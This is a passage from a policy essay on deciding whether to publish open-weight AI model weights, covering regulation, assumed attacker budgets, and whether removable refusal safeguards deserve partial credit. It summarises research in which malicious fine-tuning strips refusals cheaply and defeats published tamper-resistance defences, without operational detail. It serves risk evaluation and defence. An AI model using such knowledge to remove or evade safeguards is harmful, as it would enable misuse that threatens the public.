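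NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that developers can apply to open-weight models. Its draft guidance on misuse of advanced models, revised in January 2025, is also voluntary but more specific. It suggests leaving a margin of safety between the estimated risk and the risk a developer will tolerate, and notes that few options remain once weights are widely available.

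An executive order of 2 June 2026 told federal agencies to put a voluntary scheme in place by 1 August. Little is public about the safety reviews the administration set up that summer. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that they apparently leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that many American companies use. If so, the government is reviewing only the models whose developers can still correct a mistake after release. Özcan and colleagues had warned of a similar two-tier system in Europe.

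California's SB 53 is binding, but the duty it imposes is transparency. It requires frontier developers to disclose how they govern and reduce risks, so a developer might have to reveal that it counts a model's refusals as a safeguard.

In China, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 2023, bind providers of both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues say they mainly concern content control, intellectual property and users' rights. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026, is guidance. According to Tse and colleagues, TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee that issued its first version, wants open-source developers and communities to strengthen their rules on disclosing risks, define prohibited uses clearly and clarify who is responsible for security. All of these could help an honest company, but none involves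 testing the weights, so DeepSeek's guardrail-free test and Z.ai's worst-case rule both go further.

| Text | Status | What it asks about an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Evaluate and reduce systemic risks; version to test not specified |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to show compliance with the Act | Safeguards robust to fine-tuning attacks, in light of the release strategy |
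| NTIA report, 2024 | Advice to the US government | Officials monitor evidence and compare it with thresholds |
| NIST framework and draft guidance | Voluntary | General risk management; a margin of safety |
| US federal safety reviews, 2026 | Voluntary | Apparently nothing |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Disclose risk governance and mitigation |
| China's Interim Measures, 2023 | Binding | Control content; respect intellectual property and users' rights |
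| TC260 recommendations | Advice | Disclose risks, define prohibited uses, clarify responsibilities |

### How strong an attacker to assume

A developer testing the worst case has to decide how much money, skill and time the imaginary attacker has. This attack budget can determine the result by itself. Suppose a model completes 18 hazardous tasks after $1,000 of malicious fine-tuning and 24 after $100,000. If the limit for release is 20, the developer can publish the weights under the first budget but not the second. If it picks the budget after seeing both scores, the test does little to constrain its decision.

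*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* therefore recommends describing the attacker before the test begins, as medical researchers commit to a method of analysis before they see the results of a trial. It proposes six attributes, each divided into levels:

- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the subject, such as biology
- organisational capacity
- operational infrastructure
- money
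- time

Tests need to specify several attributes of an attacker because attackers with the same budget can differ greatly. A lone programmer with $50,000 may be able to remove a model's safeguards but not to judge whether its advice on growing a virus is sound. A small group of biologists with the same money may be able to judge the advice but not to remove the safeguards. Anthropic specified a kind of attacker when it warned that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, which is a different question from whether the model would help a novice.

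The taxonomy gives developers a common vocabulary but doesn't specify which attacker to choose. The attack budget should be at least the known cost of removing refusals, which is around $1,200 for GLM-5.3. It need not reach the cost of training an equally capable model from scratch, because an attacker who could do that gains much less from the release. OpenAI used roughly this upper limit for gpt-oss. Within that range, developers have to judge which attackers are likely. Bengio and colleagues note that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. Since one such person can share the modified model with everyone else, the budget should reflect the best-resourced person likely to do so rather than the average downloader.

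Attacks are also hard to price because researchers variously report them in training steps, tokens, computing power or effort. Casper and colleagues list these differing units among the reasons why results are hard to compare. A defence that withstands thousands of steps is less impressive if those steps took minutes and cost tens of dollars.

### Who can afford the tests

A single attack is cheap, but searching thoroughly for the best one is expensive. A tester who tried every combination of five learning rates, four sets of training data and four kinds of tampering, and repeated each five times to allow for luck, would need 400 runs. At $100 each, roughly the cost of the long attack on the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance*, the runs would cost $40,000, or $4 million for a model that costs 100 times as much to train further. This example is invented, and a sensible tester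 would drop most combinations early. But Casper and colleagues confirm that testing every attack is too expensive and that nobody yet knows which ones a tester can safely skip.

The tests do have a natural order that saves money. Let A be the risk of the model as shipped, S the risk of the stripped weights and W the risk after malicious fine-tuning. An attacker can always leave a model alone if a change makes it worse, so normally

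A ≤ S ≤ W

A developer needs to measure W only if S is below the threshold, because if S is above it, W will be too. Deciding not to publish therefore takes less testing than deciding to publish. That seems right, and it fits the advice in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* to use more demanding methods only when simpler ones don't settle the question. A developer still can't stop at A, however low it is, as gpt-oss's near-zero score on biology questions showed.

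$4 million would still be a serious expense for a university or a small company. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to models near the frontier in a hazardous subject, partly to spare everyone else that expense. A company that can afford to train such a model can usually afford to test it by attacking it. The many companies that fine-tune someone else's frontier model and publish the result are harder cases, because they may have modest budgets and their changes may have added a dangerous skill that the original developer never tested for. Hugging Face and similar sites host far too many models to test one by one, and Casper and colleagues want shared infrastructure that could check thousands of them. Özcan and colleagues look to government AI safety institutes for thresholds and documented testing methods.

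Outside testing also provides a check on developers' own results. Developers of tamper-resistant methods often report that their safeguards survive thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other teams attack safeguards added after training, the longest that Casper and colleagues know of any lasting is several hundred training steps. Some of that difference may come from how each team counts, but the rest is a good reason not to let developers evaluate their own safeguards, especially when a poor result would stop a release.

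### Attacks that improve after release

The simplest way to allow for better attacks is to require a margin between W and T, as OpenAI needed for gpt-oss. The developer would estimate how far later attacks could raise the score, G, and publish the weights only if W + G < T. If the limit were 20 tasks, a model that completes 16 in the worst case today would fail if the developer expected better methods to add six. The EU Code and NIST's draft both recommend margins without saying how large they should be, and G is hard to estimate. Casper and colleagues describe a "capability overhang", in which a little extra training or more time to reason can raise a model well above its advertised ability, and say researchers understand this poorly for open weights.

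A staged release that includes hosted fine-tuning, as Thinking Machines proposes, can also let the developer see some of these attacks before it publishes the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer planning to publish the weights should usually not restrict the training data customers submit at that stage, because it wants to see realistic misuse. Malicious customers might then have little reason to disguise what they were doing. But a patient attacker who knows the weights are coming could wait for them.

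Other intermediate steps include keeping some of the model's layers on the developer's servers, tying the model to approved hardware, and releasing it in encrypted form. None is ready for general use. Researchers don't know how much of a model must stay hidden to stop someone from reconstructing the rest, and the encryption methods work only for models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than the largest open-weight models.

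After full release, the developer can stop offering the download and publish a safer replacement. The UK AI Security Institute thinks this can slow the spread of a harmful model and make it obsolete sooner. Researchers are also developing ways to trace a model's origin from its weights, which would help show how many copies with the safeguards removed are in use and what people do with them. This evidence would come too late to correct the first decision, but it could help the next developer estimate G more accurately.

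Bengio and colleagues warn that malicious actors may also use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, because they can study it without anyone watching. Testing the four versions of the open model would not reveal this risk. A company that publishes one version of a model and hosts another, as Meta does with Muse Spark, would also have to check whether attacks developed on the published version work against the hosted one.

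### Making a dangerous model in order to measure it

To measure S and W, testers have to create a stripped or maliciously fine-tuned model. That model could leak, an employee could misuse it, or the test could produce training data and methods useful to an attacker.

The risk of creating a dangerous test copy is a poor reason for a developer that intends to publish a model's weights to skip the test. If a version with its refusals removed is too dangerous to keep on a guarded computer for a month, it is hard to see how the developer could justify publishing weights from which thousands of strangers could make the same thing. The risk is greatest when a model fails the test, because the test copy may then be the only one of its kind. The developer should delete that copy or guard it at least as carefully as its most valuable closed model.

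Testers can also reduce the hazard. They can stop as soon as S exceeds the threshold, without building the more dangerous version. They can use stand-in questions, such as those in the WMDP test, instead of asking for working instructions, although this makes the results less realistic. Outside auditors can work on the developer's machines, so that the weights don't leave those machines before anyone has decided to release them.

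Özcan and colleagues suggest pairing AI safety institutes with national security agencies to test the most sensitive subjects. The agencies would contribute classified knowledge of real threats, and the institutes would turn the findings into guidance for other countries that doesn't reveal the vulnerabilities. This would probably produce better tests than a company could design alone, but the public would have to trust conclusions it couldn't examine.

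The same conflict affects what developers publish. Casper and colleagues want openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights, and Qi and colleagues could expose the weaknesses of TAR and RepNoise only because the code and models were available. But a complete account of a successful attack on a frontier model would also show others how to carry it out. A developer can publish the scores, the assumed attacker and the amount of computing used, and give the training data and detailed methods only to independent testers. The testers could then repeat the attack, try some of their own, and report whether the developer had come close to finding the worst case.

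## Should a safeguard earn partial credit if removing it takes effort?

Removing a safeguard takes some effort, even if it is only an afternoon's work and a few dollars of computing. Giving the safeguard full credit assumes that nobody will make that effort, while giving it none assumes that everybody who matters will. A developer who gives partial credit estimates how much harm the safeguard would prevent, given who might misuse the model and what removal would take, and lowers the assessed risk by that amount.

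Partial credit is hard to fault as a way of describing risk, because a safeguard that stops some people does reduce harm. People disagree about whether the reduction is large and lasting enough to justify publishing weights that the developer can't take back.

### The case for partial credit

Few people defend partial credit for ordinary refusals outright, but several have made parts of the argument.

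Most people can't remove a safeguard or wouldn't bother. Bengio and colleagues accept that this is true of many users. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar, in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, give the example of a teenager who generates dozens of bullying messages that seem to come from different people. Such a person uses finished products and doesn't have the time or expertise to install and modify an open-weight model. The essay calls refusal training "extremely useful" against such casual adversaries, but it is describing products, where a company still runs the model and has other defences around it.

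A safeguard can also earn credit for delaying an attacker. *Representation Noising* counts a defence as viable if an attacker would have to train for longer than their time or computing power allows, so the defence doesn't have to be unbreakable. If removal takes a month, software companies have that month to repair the flaws that the model could find, and the police have time to notice the person planning to exploit them. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer on biosecurity for policymakers, argues that even making removal harder is worth something, since it is currently trivial.

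A model's size may add to the delay. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the most capable open-weight models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. He also argues that a threat depends on the user's skills and resources as well as on the model. If only a few well-equipped groups can modify a very large model, it may be some time before one of them does so and shares the result.

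### The case against

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) takes the clearest position against partial credit. It recommends that some thresholds "should not factor in model guardrails", because people can get around virtually all guardrails with jailbreaks or reverse them by fine-tuning. For open-weight models, it also recommends a wide margin, for example by setting a threshold for weapons-related ability halfway to the level of a human expert. The recommendation to ignore guardrails is based on current technology, so a much better safeguard could change it.

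At least one developer of open-weight models agrees about refusals. Thinking Machines Lab says that it can't treat them as a durable safeguard.

The main objection to the argument from skill is that an unskilled person doesn't need to remove a safeguard if someone else has already done so and shared the modified model. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026), a guide to assessing attacks on vehicle electronics, addresses a similar problem. It recommends rating an attack by how hard it is for a "follower", someone who reproduces a known attack. An assessor may depart from this only with evidence that the difficult preparatory work has to be repeated on every vehicle. Cars can stay in service for well over a decade, so methods and secrets have plenty of time to spread.

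The follower rule fits open-weight models even better than cars, because a follower can download a model whose refusals someone else has already removed, while a follower who attacks a car still has to carry out the known steps on a particular vehicle.

People who use a copy that someone else has stripped still face obstacles, which a supporter of partial credit could cite. They have to find the copy, trust a stranger's files and get hardware that can run it, and hosting sites sometimes delete copies. But most of these obstacles would exist even if the developer had never trained the model to refuse, so they belong in the estimate of S, the risk of the stripped weights, and not in the credit for the safeguard.

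The argument from delay has a similar weakness, because attacks get cheaper while the weights stay public. Raman and colleagues want thresholds to account for computing power getting cheaper and expertise becoming more common. If the cost of removing refusals halved every year, a job that costs $1,200 today would cost $150 in three years, even if nobody invented a better method.

But the danger from an old model may fall too, as defenders improve and newer models overtake it. Delay helps more against cyberattacks than against biological weapons, because vendors can repair software much faster than a country can prepare for a biological weapon.

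A developer can also gain time through a staged release, which doesn't rely on a removable safeguard and lets the developer decide when the delay ends. If it instead publishes the weights and relies on refusals for the delay, the delay ends when the first competent person chooses to remove the refusals.

The last objection is that safeguards are least effective against the people who could do the most harm. Narayanan and colleagues call refusal training pointless against anyone who can write code or has even a small budget, since a scammer or terrorist group can pay someone to fine-tune the refusals away. They advise not relying on it at all against catastrophic risks until there is a fundamental breakthrough.

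Their essay also supports a partial reply. A government that wants to find unknown software flaws can train its own model, so another company's open release may add little to what it can do. A release matters most to people who couldn't build such a model but could modify one or use a modified copy. A safeguard that stopped them would deserve a lot of credit even if it did nothing against governments. Whether today's safeguards would stop them depends on what these people can do.

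### Whom does a safeguard actually stop?

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* divides technical sophistication into five tiers. Only people in the top two can change a model's weights directly, for example by fine-tuning away its refusals. The last two columns of this table apply the tiers to a model with ordinary refusal training.

| Tier | What the person can do | Do the refusals stop them? | Do they after someone shares a stripped copy? |
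|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Write prompts in an existing interface | Often, unless a jailbreak works | Yes, unless somebody hosts the copy as a service |
| Intermediate | Run a model on their own equipment | Often, unless a jailbreak works | No |
| Advanced | Build tools and workflows around a model | Sometimes | No |
| Expert | Change the weights | No | No |
| Pioneer | Develop new methods | No | No |

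Once someone shares a copy without the refusals, the skill required to get around them drops two tiers, from Expert to Intermediate. Until then, the refusals hinder everyone in the first three tiers. Afterwards, they reliably affect only people who can't run a model themselves, and those people may never have handled the weights anyway.

Money can make up for a lack of skill, which is only one of the taxonomy's six attributes. One of the taxonomy's two example profiles is a criminal group of five people with between $50,000 and $1 million. They can build software around a model but don't modify weights. They could hire someone who does, so a $1,200 removal cost would hardly affect them.

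The other example is a radicalised graduate researcher with training in microbiology and access to a shared university laboratory. This person works alone over one to six months with less than $1,000, and can run a model but not alter it. The $1,200 and skill needed to remove the safeguard could therefore be a real barrier. This is probably the best case for partial credit, because the safeguard would hold back someone capable of serious harm. It is also the case in which a free copy with the safeguard already removed makes the most difference.

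Delays have to be fairly long to matter to people planning terrorist attacks. The taxonomy cites data on 272 terrorism cases in the United States, in which only about 5% of the plans took less than a day and the middle half took between 20 and about 95 days. A safeguard that takes an afternoon to remove might discourage someone acting on impulse, but it would barely change a plan that takes weeks or months.

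A novice in biology may be very good with computers, and so may be able to remove a model's refusals. Biological thresholds are usually about how much help someone needs with biology, not how well they can handle AI models. This weakens an argument some developers might make for partial credit, that their thresholds are about novices, who are the people a safeguard stops best. Amazon's framework, for example, refers to "a non-subject matter expert" in connection with weapons of mass destruction, and OpenAI's refers to novices with a basic relevant technical background.

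A developer who wants partial credit should therefore say which people it expects the safeguard to stop and why they couldn't get a copy with the safeguard already removed. According to the taxonomy, as of April 2026, major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely not described the attackers they had in mind.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer estimates that misuse of a model's weights with the safeguards removed would cause 4 units of harm a year. Casual users would cause 1 unit, skilled individuals 1 and professional teams 2. The developer will publish the weights only if the expected harm is below 3 units. These figures are invented, and real harm is much harder to estimate.

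The model has a safeguard that blocks nearly all the harm from casual users, a fifth of the harm from skilled individuals, and none of the harm from professional teams. Once someone shares a copy with the safeguard removed, most casual users who want one can get it.

| Group | Harm with stripped weights | Share left by the safeguard, before a copy circulates | Harm before | Share left after a copy circulates | Harm after |
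|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users | 1 | 2% | 0.02 | 90% | 0.90 |
| Skilled individuals | 1 | 80% | 0.80 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Professional teams | 2 | 100% | 2.00 | 100% | 2.00 |
| Total | 4 | | 2.82 | | 3.90 |

Before the copy appears, the safeguard prevents 1.18 of the 4 units, so it earns a 29.5% credit and the model passes with 2.82 units remaining. Afterwards, the safeguard prevents only 0.1 units, so the credit falls to 2.5% and the model fails with 3.9 units remaining.

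Most of the increase in harm, 0.88 of 1.08 units, comes from the assumption that casual users will switch to the stripped copy. If skilled individuals stayed at 80%, the total would reach 3 once a fifth of the casual users' harm got through. The first estimate is so close to the threshold that even if every casual user ignored the copy, the rise among skilled individuals would bring the total to 3.02.

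The developer also has to consider when a stripped copy is likely to appear, because it makes one decision for the whole period in which people use the model. Say that period is two years. If a stripped copy appears after a week, the average harm is about 3.89 units a year, almost the same as if it had appeared on the first day. For the average to be below 3, no stripped copy could appear for more than five sixths of the period, or 20 months. People have made hundreds of stripped versions of gpt-oss, and a model would need an unusual safeguard, or have to be very unpopular, to go that long without one.

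Another assumption is that casual users cause a quarter of the harm. That may be reasonable for harassment or petty fraud, but release thresholds are mainly about catastrophes. Suppose instead that casual users cause 0.1 units of harm, skilled individuals 0.9 and professional teams 3. With the same safeguard and no stripped copy, 3.72 units remain, so the credit is about 7% and the model fails from the start. A developer therefore can't take the percentage measured for ordinary misuse and apply it to the risk of a biological attack.

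### Does a rule of no credit discourage better safeguards?

A developer that gets no credit for a safeguard has less reason to pay for a better one. The Centre for Future Generations comes close to this argument when it says it is "far too early to dismiss" tamper-resistant designs and unlearning, and calls for more investment in them. It doesn't say that developers should get credit for these safeguards in the meantime, or that denying credit would reduce the investment.

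The worry seems misplaced for ordinary refusals. OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab both trained their open-weight models to refuse harmful requests, but neither relied on those refusals to justify publishing the weights. Both had other reasons for the training, since few businesses want a model that insults customers or helps them commit crimes. Narayanan and colleagues say this kind of training was essential to the commercial success of chatbots.

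The argument is stronger for tamper-resistant training. A no-credit rule rewards a method that reliably survives attack, because such a method lowers the risk of the stripped weights. But research usually advances gradually. A company that raised the effort of removal from a dozen training steps to several thousand would have made real progress but would get no credit. Some companies might decide the research wasn't worth finishing.

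Partial credit could easily reward the wrong work, though. In the invented example, 83% of the credit (0.98 of 1.18 units) comes from stopping casual users, which ordinary refusals already do. This is the part of the safeguard that takes the least work. The developer could earn more by making removal harder for skilled individuals, but it would lose that extra credit too once a professional team shared a copy with the safeguard removed. Casper and colleagues worry that developers will build superficial safeguards to do well in weak tests, and developers would have a stronger reason to do so if the results affected a release decision.

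Governments and foundations can also encourage gradual progress by funding the research, and developers can publish durability results for customers and other researchers to compare. Thinking Machines Lab has announced grants for safety work using its fine-tuning service. These incentives are weaker than permission to release a valuable model, but a failed experiment then wastes money instead of putting a dangerous model into circulation.

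### Credit up to a stated attack budget

One compromise is to give credit only for resistance that testers have demonstrated against an attacker with stated resources. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) provides a formal basis for this by distinguishing strong resistance, which holds however long the attacker trains, from weak resistance, which makes a successful attack require more resources than the attacker has. A developer could claim credit for weak resistance as long as it stated the attacker's assumed resources.

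In the invented example, ordinary refusals would get no credit, because any sensible budget would be enough to remove them. The harm would be 4 units, and the model would fail.

Now suppose the developer replaces them with a tamper-resistant safeguard that leaves only 10% of the harm from skilled individuals but still does nothing against professional teams. If the stated budget is that of a skilled individual, the safeguard passes the test. The estimated harm is 2.12 units, which gives the safeguard a credit of 47%, and the developer publishes the weights. If a professional team then removes the safeguard and shares the resulting copy, the harm rises to 3.9 units, as before.

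The budget must therefore match the most capable group that is likely to share a copy. Suppose an even better safeguard also withstands the professional teams' fine-tuning and halves the harm they can do. No stripped copy appears, 1.12 units remain, and the developer gets a credit of 72%. The safeguard can then no longer be removed in practice, so even a developer following the stripped-weights rule could count it. With the right budget, this compromise is almost the same as that rule, and mostly just defines "removable" more exactly.

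The remaining problem is that, once the weights are released, the attacker decides how much effort to put into removing the safeguard. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of longer training. They applied six published defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each protected model on 9,000 harmful examples at three learning rates. They made three passes through the examples and measured the results along the way.

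The attackers used no special technique against any of the defences, yet in all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The average rise was 0.372 on StrongREJECT, which scores harmful answers from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, all six protected models finished within 0.013 of the unprotected one.

One defence, VAA, kept the Zephyr model's harmfulness low throughout, and some other models became harmful only as they lost general ability, which makes them less useful to an attacker. But Zloczower and colleagues conclude that most of the defences only delayed the attack. The BECON defence in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* has the same limitation, since the model gave more harmful answers when the attacker trained it for 20 passes or used a higher learning rate.

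Zloczower and colleagues recommend plotting harmfulness against the length of the attack instead of reporting it at a single point. The plot would help a developer who wanted to claim credit for a safeguard. If the curve flattens well before the stated budget is reached, that is some evidence that an attacker with a slightly larger budget wouldn't do much better. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the credit depends on where the testers happened to stop.

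*Automotive Hardware Attacks* gives no credit for a component's particular resistance until there is evidence at the required level, and it doesn't count secrecy as resistance if an attacker could recover the secret from another unit. A similar rule for AI would give a new defence no credit until outsiders had attacked it. This would undervalue a good method for its first few months, but the record of published defences gives little reason to trust untested ones.

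### Credit for accidents only

Narayanan and colleagues' position suggests a different compromise, in which safeguards earn credit for reducing accidental harm but not for preventing deliberate misuse. Someone who doesn't intend harm has no reason to look for a copy of the model without the safeguards, so they should keep that credit even after such a copy appears.

In the invented example, the safeguard still prevents 0.1 units of harm after the copy circulates. Suppose this is the accidental part of the casual users' harm. The developer would then claim 2.5% credit from the beginning, and the model would fail at 3.9 units both before and after the copy appeared. The result would stay the same because it never depended on people staying with the official version when they had a motive to switch.

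This approach gives sensible answers, but it would rarely change a release decision, because the thresholds in most frameworks are for chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, where nearly all the expected harm is deliberate. A developer could report the benefit to ordinary users separately, as a reason to include the safeguard. The approach could matter more for AI agents that act on their own, since they may do a lot of accidental damage by deleting files or attacking systems without being asked. Even then, the developer should allow for customers who unintentionally weaken the safeguard when they fine-tune the model.

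Distinguishing accidents from misuse does not always work either. *AI safety is not a model property* argues that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used, and that it is important for models to refuse to produce it. Such a refusal can prevent deliberate harm when a company runs the model as a service, but when the weights are public, it stops only people who keep the original version.

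### Credit that expires

A developer could also accept that a safeguard will fail and count it only until then. In the invented example, the developer would claim 29.5% at release and 2.5% from the day a stripped copy appeared. In a related recommendation, Raman and colleagues say that thresholds may have to change quickly as fine-tuning becomes cheaper.

Expiring credit could work well for a hosted model, because the provider would add a stronger safeguard or withdraw the model when the credit expired. The developer of an open-weight model could do very little once its estimate had risen from 2.82 to 3.9. Tse and colleagues say that if a model moves into their red zone after release, the response has to come from the wider ecosystem. A developer that expects the credit to expire within weeks should therefore use the later figure when deciding whether to release the weights.

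The exception is a danger that lasts no longer than the safeguard. If all 4 units of harm came from software flaws that vendors would repair within 60 days, a safeguard that lasted 60 days would be enough. The developer would need good evidence for both estimates, since a copy without the safeguard that appeared on the fifth day would leave attackers 55 days to exploit the flaws. A staged release would give the same protection more safely.

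Expiry dates would be more useful for the developer's next model. If the developer had predicted that a safeguard would last six months and someone shared a copy with the safeguard removed after four days, the developer would have to explain why the same kind of safeguard should earn more than four days of credit next time.
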